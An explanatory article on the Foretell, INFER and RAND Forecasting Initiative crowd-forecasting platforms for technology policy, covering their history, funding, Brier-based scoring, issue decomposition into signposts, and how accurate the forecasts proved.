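# CSET Foretell and INFER: crowd forecasting for technology policy, 2020 to 2026

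## What Foretell and INFER were and how they worked

Foretell was a public website where volunteers, and later some paid forecasters, estimated the likelihood of particular events in technology and security policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened it in June 2020. The University of Maryland took over the site in January 2022 and renamed it INFER, short for INtegrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, took it over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built the site and ran it under all three names. The site has since closed.

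CSET wanted the site because experts kept making broad predictions that policymakers could do little with. The launch post (Foretell, 2020) quoted several, including Orville Schell's view that the United States and China were entering a cold war. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explained the project for CSET in *Future Indices*. They acknowledged that such predictions frame policy debates, but found them hard to build on because a reader cannot easily tell what evidence would count against them. They hoped that forecasts of measurable things could help analysts trace their disagreements to something specific, such as the effect of an export control on American chip makers. They also hoped that tracking dozens of trends could warn officials that the world was moving towards a situation they had planned for, even if they disagreed about how likely it was.

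The method came from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a four-year tournament that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, wanted to find the best way to estimate the chances of geopolitical events a month to a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project won. Its leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them and combined their judgments. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) reports that the project's top one or two percent, the "superforecasters", consistently did better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

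Tetlock and Mellers, writing with J. Peter Scoblic, also said this success had a limit, because a question precise enough to score cannot be a "big" question. Policymakers ask about "rising tensions" between the US and China, for example, which nobody can check against a forecast the way they can check next year's trade volume. Tetlock's remedy was to ask clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. CSET built a simplified version, in which analysts broke a broad issue into drivers and signposts and the crowd forecast the signposts.

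### From a question to a crowd forecast

Each question had a deadline and a rule for determining the answer. One Foretell question was whether the Chinese military would seize any Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea before 1 July 2021. For other questions, forecasters predicted a quantity, such as the number of new H-1B visas (for skilled workers) that the government would grant to the five largest technology companies in a year. A background note listed the database or other source that staff would use to determine the answer, or explained how they would treat borderline cases. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) gave staff sole discretion over the correct answer.

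Forecasters entered a probability between 0 and 100 percent and wrote a short rationale. INFER wanted them to revise their forecasts several times a month, because the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often. Only the last forecast of each day counted towards the score. In 2022 forecasters could not withdraw from a question, so an abandoned forecast continued to be scored. By 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), they could quit a question and receive no score for the days that followed. The 2024 rules also allowed forecasters to use ChatGPT and similar tools for research, with attribution, but banned rationales that appeared to come straight from a model, because RAND was sending forecasters' rationales to government stakeholders and wanted them to contain original analysis.

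The crowd forecast was the plain average of everyone's current probabilities. Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), which ran INFER, gave an example in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting to “augment collective intelligence”*. If three people put the chance that the 2022 Olympics would be cancelled at 80, 65 and 90 percent, the crowd forecast is about 78 percent, and it changes whenever one of them updates their forecast. INFER described the plain average as a starting point and promised to give more weight later to people with good records. Two years later, RAND's rules still described this weighting as a future plan. The delay may have made the crowd forecast less accurate. ARLIS, citing IARPA's research, said that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts could improve accuracy by as much as 30 percent.

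Foretell asked people for probabilities and averaged their answers. In a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a case on the betting site PredictIt, where a one-dollar contract on a US senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the day after an obscure firm published a dubious poll. A trader with more money can push such a price further. On Foretell nobody staked anything, and each person's number had the same weight in the average however sure they felt. Unlike an opinion survey, Foretell asked what people thought would happen rather than what they wanted, and its crowd had to be informed but not representative of the population.

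In a prediction market, people can earn money by correcting a wrong price. Foretell was a poll, so forecasters' main incentive to put in effort was their score.

### The Brier score and the relative Brier score

The Brier score of a single yes/no forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a shrug of 50 percent always scores 0.25. (Some sites add the squared error on the "no" answer as well, which doubles every figure, so scores from different places need checking before anyone compares them.)

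Cultivate Labs' software applied this to every day that a question was open. Written as a daily sum, the rule that Sempere and Lawsen describe is

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d=s}^{T}(p_d-o)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of days the question ran, $s$ the day on which the forecaster joined, $p_d$ their probability on day $d$, and $o$ the outcome. On its own the formula flatters latecomers, since the days they missed add no error. The relative Brier score deals with that by subtracting the crowd's error over the same days:

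$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{d=s}^{T}\left[(p_d-o)^2-(c_d-o)^2\right]$$

Here $c_d$ is the crowd forecast on day $d$. A negative result means less error than the crowd.

The South China Sea question can serve as an example, with invented forecasts over 100 days. China seized nothing, so the outcome is 0. If the crowd forecast was 20 percent for the first 50 days and 10 percent for the other 50, its daily errors are 0.04 and then 0.01, which average 0.025. A forecaster who said 10 percent and then 5 percent has daily errors of 0.01 and then 0.0025, which average about 0.006. That forecaster's relative Brier score is therefore about −0.019. Someone who joined only for the second half, at 5 percent, gets about −0.004. If China had made a seizure on the last day, the first forecaster's relative score would have been about +0.131, a loss seven times the size of the gain.

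The formula may not describe what the software subtracted. Elsewhere in their paper, Sempere and Lawsen subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores, not the score of the crowd forecast. Vanessa Pineda of Cultivate Labs gave a third version in *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (2021), in which a negative number meant beating the median accuracy of the crowd. The 2022 Olympics went ahead, so the three forecasters in ARLIS's example would have scored 0.64, 0.42 and 0.81, with an average of 0.62 and a median of 0.64. The crowd forecast of 78 percent would have scored 0.61, so a person who copied it would have beaten both benchmarks. If the software subtracted the average or the median, a negative relative score shows that someone did better than a typical participant, but not necessarily better than the crowd forecast a policymaker would have read.

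Foretell added up relative scores across questions instead of averaging them. In the 2020 season, the winning team, Samotsvety, scored −0.912 and the runner-up −0.062 (lower is better), according to Samotsvety's own record, *Team achievements*. Averaging would have discouraged good forecasters from answering questions on which the crowd was already nearly right, because a tiny gain there would have made their average worse. Summing avoided this problem, but Sempere and Lawsen show that it also let forecasters benefit from copying the crowd forecast on questions they knew nothing about. People who do this seldom return to update their forecasts, which makes the crowd forecast slower to react to news.

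Sempere belonged to the winning team himself. The most serious fault that he and Lawsen found is that the rule is not "proper", meaning that a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by stating a probability they do not believe. Imagine a question that runs for a year. There is a 10 percent chance that the event happens at the end of the second week, and if it has not happened by then it never will. A forecaster states $p$ for two weeks and 0 afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes at once and those two weeks are the whole of its life. If it does not, they are only 2 weeks in 52. The expected score is therefore

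$$0.1\,(1-p)^2+0.9\cdot\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

and it is lowest at about $p=0.74$. An honest 10 percent has an expected score of about 0.081, while a dishonest 74 percent has one of about 0.026, less than a third of the error.

At least one strong forecaster on Foretell, a teammate of Sempere's, noticed this incentive. Under a question on whether the government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025, he remarked that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while a "no" could only come years later, when the score would probably no longer matter to him. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that most people distort their forecasts on purpose, though they point to a question on the sister site Good Judgment Open whose early probabilities look too high in this way. The problem only affects questions that an early "yes" can close. Many of CSET's questions asked for a figure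 on a fixed date, such as a year's trade volume, and stayed open for their full length whatever the answer. Early crowd forecasts on questions that could close early deserve some suspicion.

### Who forecast

Page and colleagues reported that about 1,000 people had registered by October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. The leading forecasters Pineda interviewed that autumn included a programmer in Austria and a doctoral student of public administration in China, and none was an expert on the question topics. By January 2022, more than 2,000 people around the world had taken part. INFER was open to anyone, and its director at Maryland, Adam Russell, defended this in Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* by arguing that expertise is a poor guide to who will be right about the future. RAND staff joined in September 2024, and forecasters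 that year came from 66 countries.

A small paid group, the Pro Forecasters, did much of the work. Cultivate Labs chose the first 50 in spring 2021, mainly people who had scored well on at least ten questions and taken part extensively, and reserved a few places for people who ranked highly on other sites such as Metaculus. They received training and a monthly payment, and worked at least ten hours a month. INFER doubled the group to 100 in 2022 and paid $200 a month for eight to ten hours, or $20 to $25 an hour, according to INFER's *Pro Forecasters* (2022). The 2023 cohort had 85 members from 21 countries, half of whom lived outside the United States. Ten of the 85 were "All Stars" with slightly higher pay, according to INFER's *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* (2023). RAND had 50 Pro Forecasters in 2024 and hired six of them to mentor its analysts. The pay was still $200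 a month in 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program*. RAND also reserved a few places for scientists and other specialists with no forecasting record.

The first 50 made 45 percent of all forecasts in 2021 and, by INFER's figures, were more accurate than the wider crowd. The crowd forecast used only each person's latest number, so their weight in it did not match their share of forecasts. But it was their updates that changed the crowd forecast when news arrived.

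### Hosts, funders and closure

CSET treated Foretell as a pilot project, and the move to Maryland changed its purpose. At CSET, the centre's analysts and outside contributors proposed the topics. Russell (2022) announced the handover on 31 January 2022 in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, writing that government policymakers would define the questions and that the answers would inform policy guidance and decisions about resources. The Defense Department funds ARLIS, one of its 14 affiliated university research centres, but the money for INFER came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $7,993,780 over two years for two forecasting platforms; the award dates from September 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* (2021). The public site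 was one of several that INFER planned, with classified ones to follow.

RAND and Cultivate Labs became partners in February 2024 and launched the site under its new name that September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). Open Philanthropy made a second grant in August 2024, giving $3.4 million over two years for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he saw fit, and he put it into the forecasting platform, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* (2024). Matheny was CSET's founding director and had earlier managed the ACE programme at IARPA. The two grants total about $11.4 million.

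In May 2025 RAND (2025) still aimed to make the programme the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The programme also sponsored a tournament on a different site, Metaculus, from 1 October to 31 December that year. Anyone could enter, but only undergraduates could win prizes. Metaculus (2025) set aside $3,000 of the $10,000 in prize money for useful written comments.

According to a closing notice online by August 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative has concluded and its site is now a permanent read-only archive. The notice includes no closing date or reason, and neither is public elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's two-year gift would have run out at about that time, but this may be a coincidence, as no public document connects it to the closure.

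According to the archive's final count, 3,433 forecasters made 200,901 forecasts over seven seasons. The programme published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, roughly nine for every ten forecasts, although Sempere and Lawsen had warned that competitive scoring gives forecasters an incentive to withhold their reasoning. The archive holds the leaderboards and the 298 scored questions, each with its outcome and a record of how the crowd forecast changed over time, but comments are no longer available.

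## How policy issues were broken into questions that can be forecast

Tetlock proposed his clusters of small questions in a 2017 paper for IARPA. He and Scoblic made a fuller public case in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted to combine scenario planning with forecasting, though practitioners of the two methods tend to distrust each other. Scenario planners write detailed stories about how the world might look and ask what would be wise in each. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, invented case histories of nuclear war because it had no real history to learn from. Scenario planners think the future has too many branches for forecasters' probabilities to mean much. Forecasters answer that stories mislead people, because each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely. For example, a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait can seem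 more likely than a war with China from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

Scoblic and Tetlock thought scenario planning and forecasting could make up for each other's weaknesses. Scenarios give officials something to prepare for, but RAND researchers had just published four for China in 2050 that ranged from triumph to implosion, and no government can plan for that whole range. Forecasts give odds, but only on narrow questions, and even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years out. They suggested forecasting near-term events that would show which scenario was emerging. For "Triumphant China", they would ask whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether the Chinese economy would grow by more than ten percent in 2023. If the estimated chance of China controlling the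 island rose from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know at once. That change alone should not settle the argument about China's rise, but if forecasts on the whole cluster of questions moved the same way, Washington might need to rethink its strategy.

They wanted the questions in a cluster to differ from one another so that one misleading signpost would do less harm. They also valued questions whose answers could count against a scenario, because people who have just imagined a future tend to find evidence for it.

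### Three scenarios for 2025

CSET published its own version, *Future Indices*, the same month. The method had five steps:

1. Write a scenario set three to seven years ahead and list the drivers that would lead to it.
2. Find one or more signposts for each driver.
3. Collect each signpost's past values, show them to the crowd and ask for a forecast.
4. Measure how far the crowd forecast departs from the historical projection.
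5. Combine these departures across signposts and drivers.

Page and colleagues based their scenarios on whether US-China tensions would rise or fall and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while the industry booms, so economic and security aims repeatedly conflict and relations between the Defense Department and AI companies worsen. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry booms with the help of remote workers around the world. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the economy weakens, trade and migration shrink, and AI companies come to depend on defence money.

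Two uncertainties with two values each make four combinations. Page and colleagues left out the one in which tensions fall and the AI industry declines, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts. This was questionable, since they were building the system to find out which futures were likely but relied on expert opinion to exclude one at the start. Leaving it out also meant they had no list of drivers to watch for that future.

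The scenarios mattered because they required different policies. Export controls, for example, would play a different role in a virtually integrated industry, and a remote workforce would change what immigration policy needed to do. A government can choose policies that work tolerably in every scenario, but Page and colleagues pointed out that such hedging has drawbacks. The more likely one scenario becomes, the more the government should tailor its policies to it.

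### From US-China tensions to a number

"Increasing US-China tensions" was a driver of both Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance. Nobody can observe tension directly, so Page and colleagues chose four signposts for it: less trade between the two countries, fewer O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) issued to Chinese nationals, more Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

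Each signpost needed a question with a definite answer. For trade, Foretell asked for the total value of goods that the US and China would exchange in 2021. For visas, it asked what share would go to Chinese nationals if Trump won the 2020 election and, separately, if Biden won. For airspace, it asked how many sorties Japan's air force would fly against Chinese aircraft. That number depends on Japanese decisions as well as Chinese ones, so it could rise without any change in Chinese behaviour.

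The historical projection came from exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends a series of past values and gives recent ones more weight. It also produces a 95 percent interval, the range in which the next value should nearly always fall if the old pattern holds. Trend departure is then

$$D=\pm\frac{x-h}{w}$$

where $x$ is the crowd forecast (or the actual value, for a past year), $h$ the historical projection and $w$ the width of the interval. The sign is plus if a rise in the signpost strengthens the driver and minus if a fall does. Trade takes a minus, because falling trade counts as rising tension.

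In 2019 the two countries traded $560 billion of goods, $109 billion below the projection. The interval was $71 billion, so the trend departure was 109/71, or about 1.5. For 2021 the crowd expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. This gap was larger, but the unusual 2019 result had made the series appear more variable and widened the interval to $156 billion, so the trend departure was only 142/156, or about 0.9.

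Dividing by the interval puts trade, visas and opinion polls on one scale and stops a naturally jumpy series from raising false alarms. But it also makes the measure less sensitive to bad news that continues. The fall in 2019 lowered later projections and widened the interval, so a long enough trade war would become the trend and no longer show up as a departure from it. Similarly, a score of zero means only that a signpost is moving as it did before, so one that was rising fast is still rising fast. Trend departure suits the purpose Page and colleagues described, which was to make an analyst stop and reconsider an assumption, but it is a poor gauge of how tense relations are.

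The four signposts scored 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace. With equal weights, the driver's score is

$$\frac{0.9+1.1+0.5+0}{4}\approx 0.6$$

Page and colleagues also showed what would happen if an analyst thought trade especially important and airspace unimportant. With weights of 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for airspace and 20 percent for each of the others, the result is

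$$0.5(0.9)+0.2(1.1)+0.2(0.5)+0.1(0)\approx 0.8$$

The choice of weights makes little difference here, since no signpost pointed towards lower tension.

### The weighting problem

Page and colleagues had scores for five drivers and noted whether each scenario needed a driver to rise or fall. The crowd expected tensions and the Defense Department's investment in AI research to exceed their trends, which fitted both scenarios with rising tensions. Page and colleagues therefore judged those two scenarios to be closely matched and thought the world was moving away from the Virtually Integrated scenario.

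They did not calculate a score for each scenario, but the scores can be calculated from their figures. Each score in the table below is the simple average of the drivers' figures, with the sign reversed for any driver that would have to move the other way in that scenario.

| Driver | Trend departure | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
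| Increasing US-China tensions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Increasing Defense Department AI research investment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Increasing commercial AI research investment | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Increasing skilled migration | −0.3 | not a driver | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Increasing remote technology work | 5.2 | not a driver | −5.2 | 5.2 |
| **Average** | | **0.33** | **−0.86** | **0.86** |
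| **Average without remote work** | | **0.33** | **0.23** | **−0.23** |

Virtually Integrated ranks first by a wide margin, but only because of one signpost, the share of job advertisements for software engineers in early 2021 that would allow remote work. If that signpost is left out, the averages agree with Page and colleagues. When it is included, Virtually Integrated would lead at any remote-work score above about 2.6, half the score the crowd forecast implied.

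It is hard to say whether 5.2 should have that much influence. Remote work was part of the Virtually Integrated scenario, and a jump of that size was the kind of surprise the system was meant to catch. But the pandemic had sent office workers home everywhere, and an engineer in Denver who works from home for a company in San Francisco does not make the industry more global. This was also the driver's only signpost, so there was no other to check it against.

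Reasonable ways of handling the outlier give different results. If each driver's score were capped at 1 in either direction, Tense Economic-Security Balance would lead alone at 0.33, with the other two scenarios close to zero. If analysts took the median driver instead of the average, Tense Economic-Security Balance and Domestic & Securitized would tie at 0.2, and Virtually Integrated would score −0.2. Page and colleagues expected that big changes would not be sensitive to debatable technical choices. The remote-work jump was big enough to show up under any method, but its implications for the scenarios depended on how analysts handled the outlier.

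They stopped at the drivers because, they wrote, until they had more drivers and signposts, a second round of averaging would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting them without adding insight. That was sensible, and the table supports it. But they still announced which two scenarios were most likely, which required weighting the drivers somehow. In effect, they used the direction of each driver and ignored its size, so a departure of 5.2 counted no more than one of 0.2. They also had little evidence on what separated the two leading scenarios, because Foretell had not yet asked its questions about globalisation and about friction between the Defense Department and industry.

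Even with better weights, the scores would not have shown how likely each scenario was. An average of 0.33 means only that a scenario's drivers are running somewhat ahead of their past trends.

### INFER's version

Cultivate Labs developed the approach into what it called issue decomposition, borrowing from techniques that US intelligence analysts use to structure their reasoning. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), first published under the INFER name, credits both Foretell and the *Foreign Affairs* article. Under this method, analysts started from one strategic question instead of a set of scenarios. They could divide a broad driver into sub-drivers before choosing signposts, which INFER called signals. In an example from ARLIS, the question was how green trends might affect oil and gas companies, and the drivers were regulation, changing energy production and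 the spread of electric vehicles.

The strategic questions were closer to what an official might ask than CSET's scenarios had been. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* includes questions on whether the US would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics and whether the semiconductor supply chain would suffer significant disruption. INFER also ran decomposition workshops for government stakeholders in 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's review of that year.

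For its work on Iran's nuclear programme, INFER brought in Beth Sanner, a former Deputy Director of National Intelligence who advised the project. With her it settled on the question "Will Iran produce a nuclear weapon?" and three drivers, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative sets out in an explainer:

- **Iran's external threat environment.** Attacks on nuclear sites, cooperation among Iran's enemies and military support from Russia or China would all affect how much Iran felt it needed a deterrent. INFER asked whether anyone would attack an Iranian nuclear or missile facility in the next six months.
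- **Preferences inside Iran.** These could change with a new leader, economic pressure or public opinion. INFER asked whether Ali Khamenei would flee or cease to be Supreme Leader before 1 March 2024.
- **International incentives and disincentives.** Sanctions and agreements change what a weapon would cost Iran. INFER asked whether Iran would announce before 2025 that it was leaving the 2015 nuclear deal.

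INFER asked mostly about events that would either happen or not, whereas CSET had asked mostly about quantities. A yes/no event has no trend line, so INFER lost the comparison with history that had been central to CSET's method and tracked changes in the forecast probabilities instead. But it could ask about events such as an air strike or a change of leader, which may matter more than anything in a trade database.

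Such questions need careful rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive shows that the attack question did not require anyone to identify the attacker, but the press had to describe the event as an attack and not an accident. In November 2023, staff added that strikes on ships, aircraft and other military vehicles would not count. For the nuclear deal question, the initiative's rules counted only an announced withdrawal. Iran had been breaching the deal's limits for years while remaining a party to it, so the answer could be "no" even if Iran's nuclear program advanced substantially.

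INFER included a question in the same set about Iran's technical ability to build a bomb, although this was not one of the three drivers. The question was whether international inspectors would find uranium enriched to 90 percent, roughly weapons grade. Inspectors had reported particles enriched up to 83.7 percent in February 2023, but they found none at 90 percent before the question closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative records a final crowd forecast of 0 percent.

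Recomposition was the least developed part. Managers, data analysts and subject experts were to say how the forecasts fitted together, and the product could be a dashboard, a written summary or an index. INFER's general account gave no rule for getting from the signposts to the strategic question. The reason this is hard is easiest to see with a single signpost. If $q$ is the chance of an attack, the chance that Iran produces a weapon is

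$$P=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is the chance of a weapon if there is an attack and $b$ the chance if there is none. The crowd supplied $q$, and its final forecast was 29 percent. It did not supply $a$ or $b$.

Suppose two analysts both put the chance of a weapon at 15 percent if nobody attacks Iran. One agrees with INFER that an attack would make Iran want a deterrent, and raises the figure to 40 percent if one happens. The other thinks bombs would wreck the programme, and lowers it to 10 percent. Using the same crowd forecast of an attack, the first arrives at 22 percent overall and the second at 14. If the risk of an attack then rises, the first analyst's overall estimate will rise and the second's will fall. Decomposition has shown where they disagree, as CSET had hoped, but more forecasts of attacks will not settle the disagreement.

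### Choosing questions by their value of information

The method also left analysts to judge by instinct which signposts were worth asking about. Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus later addressed this in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which restored full scenario planning as the first step. Analysts agree on the issue and its stakeholders, write scenarios, and break these into drivers, sub-drivers and signposts. Before turning signposts into questions, they filter them by value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to change someone's view of the larger issue.

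The Iran example shows how this works. One simple measure is the amount by which an analyst can expect their Brier score on the strategic question to fall once they learn what happened to the signpost. For a yes/no signpost it comes to

$$V=q(1-q)(a-b)^2$$

The first part is largest when the signpost has a 50 percent chance of happening, and it falls to zero when the answer is certain. The second part is large when the answer would change the analyst's mind. $V$ is about 0.013 for the analyst who expects an attack to push Iran towards a bomb and about 0.0005 for the one who expects it to set the programme back slightly, so the question is worth about 25 times as much to the first analyst. Once the crowd forecast on the uranium question reached 0 percent, that question had no value left for either analyst, however alarming a "yes" would have been.

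In *Conditional Trees*, Hickman had already worked with McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues on a way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and drew up 75 questions whose answers would lead participants to revise their views substantially. They then asked how informative each question would be about that outcome. Foretell's analysts had instead chosen signposts that seemed to represent a driver well. Trade volume, for example, may be an excellent measure of US-China tensions without changing anyone's expectations for 2025.

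In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, analysts next draw a map linking the chosen questions to their signposts and drivers. As forecasts change, the analysts use the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. When an outcome surprises them, they check their assumptions and revise the decomposition. They time their briefings for policymakers to fit the government's planning cycle.

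Value of information could also help with the weighting problem. The estimates $a$ and $b$, which show whether a question is worth asking, also show how much its forecast should change the larger one. If learning that software companies were hiring remotely would hardly change an analyst's view of 2025, the analyst should give that signpost little weight, even with a trend departure of 5.2. But $a$ and $b$ are judgments about the distant, complicated outcomes that forecasters are worst at predicting. Many years may pass before anyone can check them, and at most one of the two can ever be checked, because the attack either happens or it does not.

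## How accurate the forecasts were

In March 2021 CSET checked the crowd's accuracy on the first 16 signposts with known outcomes. For each one it compared the error of the crowd's mean forecast with the error of the historical projection. It measured both errors on the trend departure scale, where 0.5 means half the width of the projection's 95 percent interval. The crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was more accurate on nine signposts and less accurate on two. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

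US-China trade in 2020 was one of the wins. The historical projection was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast was $510 billion and the actual total was $560 billion, so the trend departures were

$$\text{actual}=\frac{560-635}{151}\approx-0.5\qquad\text{forecast}=\frac{510-635}{151}\approx-0.8$$

A minus sign here means only that the value was below the projection, because CSET did not reverse the sign for trade this time. The projection missed by 0.5 and the crowd by 0.3. The crowd correctly predicted that trade would fall short of its trend but overestimated the shortfall. A forecast of no change from 2019 would have been more accurate than either, because trade that year had also been $560 billion.

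The table below gives CSET's rounded figures for half of the signposts. It lists the three on which the crowd gained most, then trade, the two on which the crowd lost, and two questions about facial recognition.

| Signpost | Actual trend departure | Crowd's forecast of it | Projection's error | Crowd's error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software engineering jobs open to remote work | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
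| News articles on privacy and security | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Share of O-1 visas going to Chinese nationals | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| US-China trade | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New funding for private technology companies | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Computer vision's share of papers | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negative framing of facial recognition in the press | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
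| New funding for facial recognition companies | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The crowd expected facial recognition to attract about as much money and controversy as past trends implied, but it attracted much less of both. CSET found these errors useful because they showed where conventional wisdom was wrong.

CSET's full table allows some further checks that it did not publish. The projection's errors add up to 8.7 and the crowd's to 4.3, a reduction of 4.4. The first three rows above supply 3.0 of that. On the other 13 signposts the mean errors are 0.35 for the projection and 0.25 for the crowd, a much smaller gap. (These sums correct an apparent misprint. CSET lists a projection error of 0.5 for the ratio of AI publications to job postings, but the actual trend departure was −0.9, so the error must be 0.9. The published mean of 0.54 also requires this.)

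The count of wins is also inconclusive. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 7 percent of the time (two-sided sign test, ignoring ties). That calculation assumes the signposts were independent, but the pandemic affected many of them at once.

The crowd looks better as a warning system, one of the uses CSET intended. CSET counted a trend departure of 0.3 or more as moderate and one above 1 as large, though it said these cut-offs were arbitrary. The crowd forecast at least a moderate departure on eight signposts, and all eight then departed from trend in the direction it expected. The crowd missed four other departures: the two on facial recognition, one on the Defense Department's AI grants and one on funding for private technology companies.

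### The pandemic and the benchmark

CSET urged caution because the sample was small, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions had stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters could have looked up early data. Where this risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast from an earlier date and found no material difference. It planned to close future questions before the forecast period began.

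A bigger limitation is that the historical projection was easy to beat in 2020. Forecasters knew that offices had closed and could expect advertisements for remote jobs to soar, while the projection continued the old trend. At least five of the 16 results fell outside the projection's 95 percent intervals, compared with about one if the intervals had been reliable.

The trade question shows how much recent news helped. By the end of August 2020, the United States and China had exchanged $332 billion of goods, according to the background note to *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2021?* (2020), a question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. That is a pace of $498 billion for the year, close to the crowd's forecast of $510 billion. Extending that pace through December would have missed by $62 billion, compared with $50 billion for the crowd and $75 billion for the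 projection. The crowd still beats this estimate, but by less than it beats the projection. CSET's test is decent evidence that people who follow the news can improve on a trend line when the trend breaks, but it does not show that they would beat an analyst who adjusted the trend line for the same news.

The following year, however, the historical projection was more accurate than the crowd. The crowd's final forecast for 2021 gave a 63 percent chance that trade would be no higher than the $560 billion of 2020, and only a 9 percent chance that it would exceed $640 billion, which it did. The historical projection in *Future Indices* had been about $647 billion. Forecasters seem to have expected the slump to last. They raised their forecasts for 2022, but not by enough. In *What will total U.S. trade volume with China be in 2022?* (2021), they gave a 56 percent chance to a total between $525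 billion and $650 billion and a 30 percent chance to the range above it, which turned out to be correct.

### The 2025 scenarios in hindsight

Tense Economic-Security Balance, which combined rising US-China tensions with a booming AI industry, was the closest of CSET's three scenarios for 2025 to what happened. In *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) describe repeated spikes in tension over trade and Taiwan that year, before a series of agreements late in the year steadied relations somewhat. Virtually Integrated, in which tensions subside, was much less accurate.

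Domestic & Securitized fits the tensions but not the economy, because American technology companies were investing heavily in AI data centres. The boom also reached their suppliers. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, foresaw a large drop in sales in China but did not expect its total sales to fall in 2026. This is according to the background to another archived question, *How much net income will ASML report in Q1 2026?* (2026), which also lists AI as a source of continuing demand.

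This match covers only US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, not the rift between the Defense Department and AI companies that Tense Economic-Security Balance also included.

In October 2020 Page and colleagues had narrowed the three scenarios to the two with rising tensions. The right one was among them, but two picked at random would have included it two times in three, so this success alone proves little. CSET's test included three of the four signposts it had used for tensions (trade, visas and public opinion). Their actual departures averaged about 0.9 toward higher tension, compared with 0.6 in the crowd forecasts, so the early evidence on tensions was in the right direction and stronger than the crowd expected.

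The signposts gave almost no sign of the coming AI boom. The crowd had expected commercial AI investment to run slightly above trend, by 0.2, which Page and colleagues read as mild support for Tense Economic-Security Balance. But the first results for the three signposts behind that driver were all below trend: −0.3 for private technology funding, −0.2 for machine learning jobs and −0.1 for the revenue of the largest technology companies. Under CSET's method, those results would have favoured Domestic & Securitized. In CSET's test, the crowd's forecasts were accurate for every signpost except private funding, so the weakness lay in the signposts themselves.

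The signposts covered only a few months, and the boom took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Trade was also an unreliable indicator of tensions over a longer period. The crowd had seen a warning in trade, but trade recovered in 2021, which would have removed that warning four years before the trade war of 2025. Short-term signposts have to be measured repeatedly to be of much use in judging a scenario five years away, and even then they may show a change only once it is under way.

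### The archive and the Pro Forecasters

No test like CSET's exists from the later years. INFER and RAND mostly used the relative Brier score to report how forecasters compared with one another, as do the archived leaderboards. These comparisons cannot show how accurate the crowd was, because forecasters would rank much the same if everyone's errors were larger.

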